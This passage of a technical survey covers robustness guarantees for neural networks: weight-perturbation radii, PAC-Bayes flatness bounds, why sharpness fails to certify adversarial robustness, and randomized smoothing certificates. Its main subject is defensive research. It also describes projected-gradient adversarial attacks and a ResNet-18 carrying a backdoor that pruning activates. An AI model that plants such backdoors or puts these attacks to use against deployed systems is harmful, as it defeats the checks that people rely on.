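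Interval methods also lose precision because of the wrapping effect. If we rotate a square by 45 degrees and draw an upright box around it, the box is 1.41 times as wide as the square. After ten rounds, each starting from the previous box, the box is 32 times as wide, although the square never grew. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, found that this effect makes interval bounds far too loose even in networks with only linear layers. They got much tighter bounds by tracking how the quantities depend on one another. They studied changes to inputs, but an interval that begins with a weight change passes through the same layers.

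### A radius from the margin and the slope

A simpler bound covers changes to all layers and works for any architecture. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove that any weight change Δ that alters a correct answer must satisfy

γ ≤ √2 · K · ‖Δ‖

Here γ is the margin, and K is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the vector of output scores can change per unit of weight change. The factor √2 arises because a change in the scores can lower one score while raising another. The inequality implies that a weight change smaller than γ/(√2 K) cannot change the model's answer.

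They applied the bound to one image and a ResNet-18 with a backdoor that pruning activates. The margin was 2.55 and K was about 564, which gives a radius of 0.0032. Pruning 10% of the weights changed them by 0.0020, which is within the radius, and the model's answer stayed the same. The answer flipped only at 17% pruning, when the change reached 0.0914, or 29 times the radius. The bound is conservative for this image, but much less so than Weng and colleagues' bound for the earlier layers of their network.

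The weak point of the guarantee is K, a Lipschitz constant that has to hold at every set of weights within the radius. Evans and Tanner estimated K from the slope at the trained weights alone, which is valid only if the slope doesn't increase nearby. The theorem is sound, but 0.0032 is an estimate of what it would guarantee.

When only one layer changes, the smallest change that produces a chosen set of output scores can be calculated exactly, provided that the later layers are invertible. In a five-layer toy network that met this condition, the calculated minimum for the fourth layer was 0.104, and an optimizer searching for a small change found one of 0.110 that flipped the answer. Modern networks don't strictly meet the condition. For the language model Phi-2, the paper replaces the later layers with a linear approximation and describes the result as a tool for sensitivity analysis rather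 than a formal certificate.

### Bounds for random weight changes

*Flatness and Generalization* (2026) sorts most flatness-based generalization bounds into two families. The first starts from the fact that SGD with a large step size can settle only in fairly flat minima, then bounds how badly such minima can generalize. Tan and colleagues' stability argument starts similarly but does not bound the generalization gap. The second family, PAC-Bayes bounds, deals directly with weight changes, but only random ones.

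A PAC-Bayes theorem concerns a network whose weights come from a probability distribution. Its user fixes one distribution, the prior, before seeing the training data and may choose a second one, the posterior, afterwards. The average loss on new data under the posterior is then at most the average training loss plus a penalty, which grows with the distance between the two distributions. Foret and colleagues used a prior centered on zero and a posterior that adds normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ to each trained weight. For k weights, N training examples and a loss between 0 and 1, they proved that with probability 1 − δ

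E[new loss at w + ε] ≤ E[training loss at w + ε] + √( (¼k log(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ²)) + ¼ + log(N/δ) + 2 log(6N + 3k)) / (N − 1) )

where E is the average over the noise ε. The inequality doesn't limit how much the noise raises the training loss, which anyone with the data can measure. It limits how much worse the noisy network can do on new data than on the training data. It needs no assumption about the shape of the loss surface, but it also allows some noise vectors to do great harm, as long as the average stays low.

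For large networks, the penalty makes the bound useless. With 15 million weights and 50,000 examples, the penalty can be below 1 only if the noise is more than eight times the size of a typical weight, which would erase most of what the network learned in training.

Foret and colleagues moved from random changes to worst-case sharpness in their theorem by replacing the average noisy training loss with the highest training loss within distance ρ. They also assumed that noise doesn't lower the expected loss on new data, which they expect to hold for a finished network but not for arbitrary weights. If the typical weight is 0.01 and ρ is 0.05, the theorem's penalty is at least 31. The loss can't exceed 1, so the theorem still holds but doesn't rule out any possible value of the loss.

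*Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) gives a similar bound that replaces the noisy training loss with the ordinary training loss plus kσ²λ/2, where λ is now the largest curvature in any direction. The bound requires a limit C on the loss's third derivatives and adds the term Ck³σ³/6. If λ is 24, as in Foret and colleagues' network trained without SAM, keeping the curvature term down to 0.1 limits the noise to about 0.000024 per weight. At that level, the penalty is about 30 times the largest possible loss, and the third-derivative term is 7 million times C. More noise would shrink the penalty but raise the other two terms.

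The number of weights causes most of this looseness. Haddouche, Viallard and colleagues (2025), in *A PAC-Bayesian Link Between Generalisation and Flat Minima*, avoid an explicit dependence on it by using bounds that contain gradients. Among other tools, they use the Poincaré inequality, by which normally distributed noise of variance σ² gives the loss a variance of at most σ² times the average squared norm of the gradient. If the gradient stays small throughout the neighborhood, the loss can't vary much there. Haddouche and colleagues conclude that flat minima, whose neighbors are also nearly optimal, help generalization. The number of weights can still matter indirectly, because the squared gradient norm adds up contributions from every weight.

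These bounds depend on the level of the gradient, which directional sharpness discards. Proving the average of s_t² along with the score would not be enough, because that average is taken over ten mini-batches at almost unchanged weights, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound requires averages over the whole noise distribution.

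## What the score says about small changes to the input

An attacker who can't change a model's weights can still change the data it receives. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. For an image x with correct label y, it is an image x + δ that the model doesn't label y, where the change δ stays within some limit. Researchers usually measure δ either by the largest change to any pixel value, often limited to 8/255 of the brightness range, or by its Euclidean length (the L2 norm).

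The standard way to find such an image is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves the image slightly uphill, pulls it back within the limit if necessary, and repeats. SAM makes a similar uphill move, but on the weights instead of the image. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025), ten such steps reduced an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 0%.

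Directional sharpness measures how the loss responds to changes in the weights, so it can support a claim about changes to the input only if the two are related.

### From an input change to a weight change

For a linear model, every input change has exactly the same effect on the output as some weight change. Suppose the weights are w = (3, −4) and the input is x = (2, 1), so the output is 2 and the model classifies x as positive. Moving the input by (−0.3, 0.4) changes the output to −0.5, and so does changing the weights by (−1, −0.5) instead. In general, an input change δ has the same effect as the weight change (w · δ)x/‖x‖², whose size is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖/‖x‖. So if no weight change smaller than R can alter the classification of x, no input change smaller than R‖x‖/‖w‖ can either.

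However, the equivalent weight change depends on x, and an attacker can choose a different δ for every image. A flat training loss only limits how much one weight change can raise the average loss over all the examples. If the average over 50,000 examples rises by at most 0.001, the loss on a single example can still rise by 50.

Nonlinear layers cause a further problem. In a fully connected network, the identity still holds for the first layer, because the altered weights send the same signals to the rest of the network. In a convolutional layer, the same few weights apply all over the image, so usually no weight change can reproduce the change to the input. For layers after the first, the identity can fail completely. Suppose a rectifier receives the input −1, and its output is multiplied by a final weight w. Raising the rectifier's input to 1 changes the model's output from 0 to w. But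 if the input stays at −1, the model's output is 0 whatever the value of w.

### From flatness to a radius

Walter and colleagues deal with this by splitting the network in two. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers called features, φ(x), and one last layer of weights, w, turns the features into a score for each class. They call this last set of weights the penultimate layer, since a softmax, which converts the scores into probabilities, comes after it. They measure its relative sharpness, a simplified form of the measure that Petzka and colleagues proposed:

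κ = ‖w‖² × (trace of the Hessian with respect to w)

The trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. For cross-entropy and a single image, it has a simple closed form, which gives

κ = ‖w‖² × Σ p_j(1 − p_j) × ‖φ(x)‖²

where p_j is the probability that the network assigns to class j. Relative sharpness is therefore the product of the size of the weights, a term for the network's confidence, and the size of the features.

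The argument from κ to an input radius takes two steps. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for the earlier layers, so that an image change of size δ changes the features by at most Lδ. If the features have length at least r, this is at most a fraction Lδ/r of their length. The last layer is linear, so the feature change has the same effect as changing w by at most the same fraction. A Taylor expansion then limits the rise in loss. If the network has fitted the image exactly, so that the slope is zero, this gives

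rise in loss ≤ δ²L²κ/(2r²) + δ³kmL⁶‖w‖³/(24r³)

for k classes, m features and images of length at most 1.

The published inequality lacks the factor ‖w‖³ and can't hold without it, because multiplying w by 50 makes the loss on a misclassified image about 50 times as large while κ shrinks. The published formula for the radius also contains cube roots because of a mistake in solving the equation for δ. When the first term dominates, the largest δ that keeps the rise below b is (r/L)√(2b/κ), so cutting the sharpness to a quarter of its value doubles the radius. Neither correction changes the main conclusion that lower sharpness enlarges the guaranteed radius only up to a ceiling.

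Even the largest radius the bound can guarantee may be very small. With ten classes, 512 features, L = 10, r = 5, ‖w‖ = 2 and an allowed loss increase of 0.5, it would be only 0.0033, or 0.3% of the length of the largest image, even if κ were zero. Walter and colleagues don't intend the bound to be tight, and they note that Lipschitz constants for whole networks tend to be too coarse to be useful, while local ones are too hard to compute. Zero slope is also a strong assumption, since the loss on individual images can have a large slope even at a minimum of the training loss.

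### Why confident mistakes look flat

The correct label doesn't appear in the formula for κ. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights for class j is (p_j − y_j)φ(x), where y_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Differentiating again removes y_j because it is a constant. With two classes, the confidence term is therefore the same whether the network is right or wrong:

| Probability of the correct class | Answer | Loss | Confidence term |
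|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 0.01 | 0.0198 |
| 0.6 | Right | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | Wrong | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | Wrong | 4.61 | 0.0198 |

If the weights and features have the same size, a confident mistake looks 24 times flatter than a hesitant correct answer.

Walter and colleagues found that as a ten-step attack altered an image, relative sharpness rose to a peak and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept climbing. The peak marks the decision boundary, where the network is least certain. They call the region beyond it the "Uncanny Valley". There the network is confident but wrong, and the loss surface is very flat. Sharpness also rose and then fell in example attacks on three language models (Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco). In a preliminary test, a simple threshold on sharpness distinguished clean images from attacked ones with 92% accuracy, although the attacker wasn't trying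 to avoid detection.

They then changed the sharpness of a trained network by multiplying its last layer by a factor s. This barely affects which class gets the highest score, but a larger s makes the network more confident and therefore flatter. They used a weak attack, with 25 steps and a total length of at most 0.025, which left the original network's accuracy at 90.33%. With large s, the rise in loss along the attack shrank towards zero for most images. At s = 50, the loss in one example stayed almost constant and then rose sharply at a certain distance. This distance varied between images and was larger for those where the network had been flatter before the scaling, though the relationship was weaker on CIFAR-100.

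This flatness can be misleading. At s = 100, a stronger ten-step attack that had reduced accuracy to 0% left it at 93%, even though every adversarial example from the original network also fooled the scaled one. The adversarial examples are as close as before, but the usual way of finding them no longer works. If the correct class leads by 10 points, the other classes have probabilities of at most about 0.00005. Multiplying the scores by 100 reduces that to e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the attack has no slope to follow.

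Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness gives local but not global robustness. Flatness measured at an image limits how fast the loss rises nearby, but it doesn't show how far away the nearest mistake is. Their comparison of an ordinary network with one trained on adversarial examples supports this. The adversarially trained network had stable regions about 20 times as wide around its images, yet its curvature was similar, even slightly higher (1.0 compared with 0.6). They attribute this to its lower confidence.

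### Flatness of the loss on adversarial examples

An earlier study, by Stutz and colleagues in 2021, found a strong link between flatness and robustness, but only when they measured flatness on the robust loss, which is a network's loss on adversarial examples. They compared many variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and measured how much each network's robust loss rose under random changes to the weights. This rise had a correlation of 0.85 with the robust loss itself. When they measured flatness on the ordinary loss instead, the correlation with robust loss was 0.27.

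For example, standard adversarial training gave an error rate of 62.8% on attacked images, and the robust loss rose by 1.21 under random weight changes. Adding unlabelled images to the training reduced these figures to 48.9% and 0.32. One exception was a method designed to find flat regions, which had the smallest rise (0.28) but an error rate of 58.6%. The correlation was also weaker, at 0.54, for the worst weight changes the researchers could find than for random ones.

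Directional sharpness uses the ordinary training loss. It measures fluctuation in sharpness rather than its level, so the figure of 0.27 doesn't apply to it directly. Still, that figure gives little reason to expect a strong link between directional sharpness and robustness.

### What a robustness certificate delivers

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee about inputs without using the loss surface at all. It replaces a classifier with a smoothed version, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within an L2 radius of

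R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, and p_B is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With two classes, the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and at least 90% of noisy copies get the same answer, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

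The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and altering the image shifts the whole cloud. Among classifiers that give the top answer on 90% of the original cloud, the one that loses that answer fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, 1.28 standard deviations from the image. A shift of 0.64 moves the centre of the cloud onto this boundary, so the top answer's share falls to half. Any other classifier that meets the 90% condition keeps at least that share. The same example shows that nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

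In practice, the probabilities come from sampling. If 9,200 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 99.9% confidence that the true share is at least 90%. Even if all 10,000 agree, the lower bound on the true share at that confidence level is only 99.93%, which gives a radius of 1.6.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guarantee at the given radius:

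| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel value by the full 255 levels or 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels each. Certifying larger radii required more noise, which made the classifier less accurate. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a provider has to deploy that version and run it many times for each image. But the method works for any architecture, and a customer with the weights can apply it without the training data or the provider's help.

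*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) certifies a model over a whole population of inputs. It defines adversarial risk as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly until an attack makes it fail. A model is (α, ζ)-safe if a test declares its risk below α, and the test has at most a probability ζ of declaring this for an unsafe model. The test uses labelled examples from outside the training set. For each attack setting, such as the number of steps, it calculates the probability of seeing so few successful attacks if the risk were above α. It then uses the largest of these probabilities, so the result holds for any setting the attacker chooses.

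Suppose α is 10%, ζ is 5% and there are 1,000 examples. If the best setting succeeds on 60 of them, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of 4.1%, which is below ζ, so the model passes. With 70 successes, the probability is 17% and the model fails. In the experiments, vision transformers were generally more robust than ResNets, and large models more robust than small ones.

This guarantee covers one type of attack up to a fixed size, whereas a smoothing radius covers every change to the input within that radius. Walter and colleagues' network with s = 100 would probably pass a test against projected gradient descent, because that attack could no longer find the adversarial examples. An attack that reused adversarial examples from the unscaled network would still fool it.

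### Why a certified model may still be insecure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that even per-input certificates don't make a model secure, because a certified answer may still be wrong. Their example is a classifier that returns the same class for every input with a fixed probability of 0.75. Every input gets a certificate, but the classifier is useless. Its adversarial risk is zero by Feng and colleagues' definition, because no attack can change its answer.

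An adversarial example can also have a large certified radius if it lies well inside the wrong class's region, so a user may wrongly take a large radius as a sign that the image is genuine. The certificate can still show that an attack didn't change the model's answer. If the attacker can move an image by at most 0.5 and the image received has a certified radius above 0.5, the model would have given the original image the same answer, so the attack didn't cause any mistake. This reasoning depends on knowing the attacker's limit, and real attackers don't have to keep to one.

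The choice of norm matters for the same reason. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If they all change at once by the same amount, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of at most 0.5/√3,072, or 2.3 brightness levels, in each value. The usual test allows changes of up to 8 levels. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers only a third of a level. Rotations and other geometric changes usually fall outside such radii. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates can use them to rule out places to search for adversarial examples, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

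They accept that a partial guarantee can improve security, but worry that the word "certified" will lead users to neglect other defences. This criticism is mostly about how people describe and use certificates, and doesn't dispute the mathematics. It applies more strongly to a score that comes without a radius.

### Directional sharpness and inputs

Tan and colleagues do not prove a radius within which changes to an input leave the prediction unchanged, and they report no tests with adversarial examples. They treat robustness auditing as a separate field and mention adversarial robustness only as one of the benefits of SAM. For this benefit they cite Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), whose method, as Stutz and colleagues describe it, flattens the robust loss during adversarial training, whereas standard SAM flattens the ordinary loss. Walter and colleagues cite later work in which sharpness-aware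 training improved robustness without adversarial examples. SAM may therefore make models more robust, but this would not necessarily mean that a model with a good score is robust.

A small example shows that the score alone can't determine a radius. Suppose each input has two numbers. The first is 1 or 2 in size, the second is a thousandth of the first, and both have the same sign as the correct label. A linear classifier answers with the sign of its output and uses the two-class version of cross-entropy. If a ten-step probe with one example per step draws five inputs of each size, and ε is negligible, the results are:

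| Weights | Mistakes | Smallest change that can flip an answer | Directional sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | None | 1 | 0.35 |
| (10, 0) | None | 1 | 4.5 |
| (0, 1,000) | None | 0.001 | 0.35 |

The models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1,000) give the same output for every input of this kind, so they have the same loss and the same generalization gap. Even a perfect measure of generalization would give them the same value, although the second model is 1,000 times easier to fool. The model with weights (10, 0) has the same decision boundary as the one with weights (1, 0), but its score is 13 times as high because it is more confident. Training with a penalty on large weights would favour (1, 0), so the example shows a possible case rather than a typical one.

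Researchers could test whether the score tracks robustness in practice, starting with the 1,152 networks from Tan and colleagues' correlation study, since the main new work would be attacking them. Accuracy under attack at the usual limit of 8 levels would be uninformative because most ordinary networks would score close to 0%. They should instead find the smallest change to each test image that flips the network's prediction, and take the median for each network. They would need several kinds of attack, including examples transferred from other networks, because attacks that rely on the slope can fail where it vanishes, even if the network isn't robust.

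The study should compare networks with the same architecture and optimizer, after rescaling their outputs to similar levels of confidence. If networks with lower scores still had larger median distances, and the score predicted those distances better than average loss or static sharpness did, that would be good evidence of a link. The study should also include adversarially trained networks, because their distances really are larger. Even then, the result would be a prediction about typical images, not a guarantee for any particular one.

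Given Stutz and colleagues' results, a version of the score that uses adversarial examples seems more promising. At each step of the probe, the program would attack the mini-batch before measuring the sharpness and updating the weights. A ten-step attack would add ten gradients to the two that each step of the probe already needs, so the probe would take about six times as much computation. If proving time grew in proportion, proving a default probe of VGG-11 would take about 29 hours instead of 4.9.
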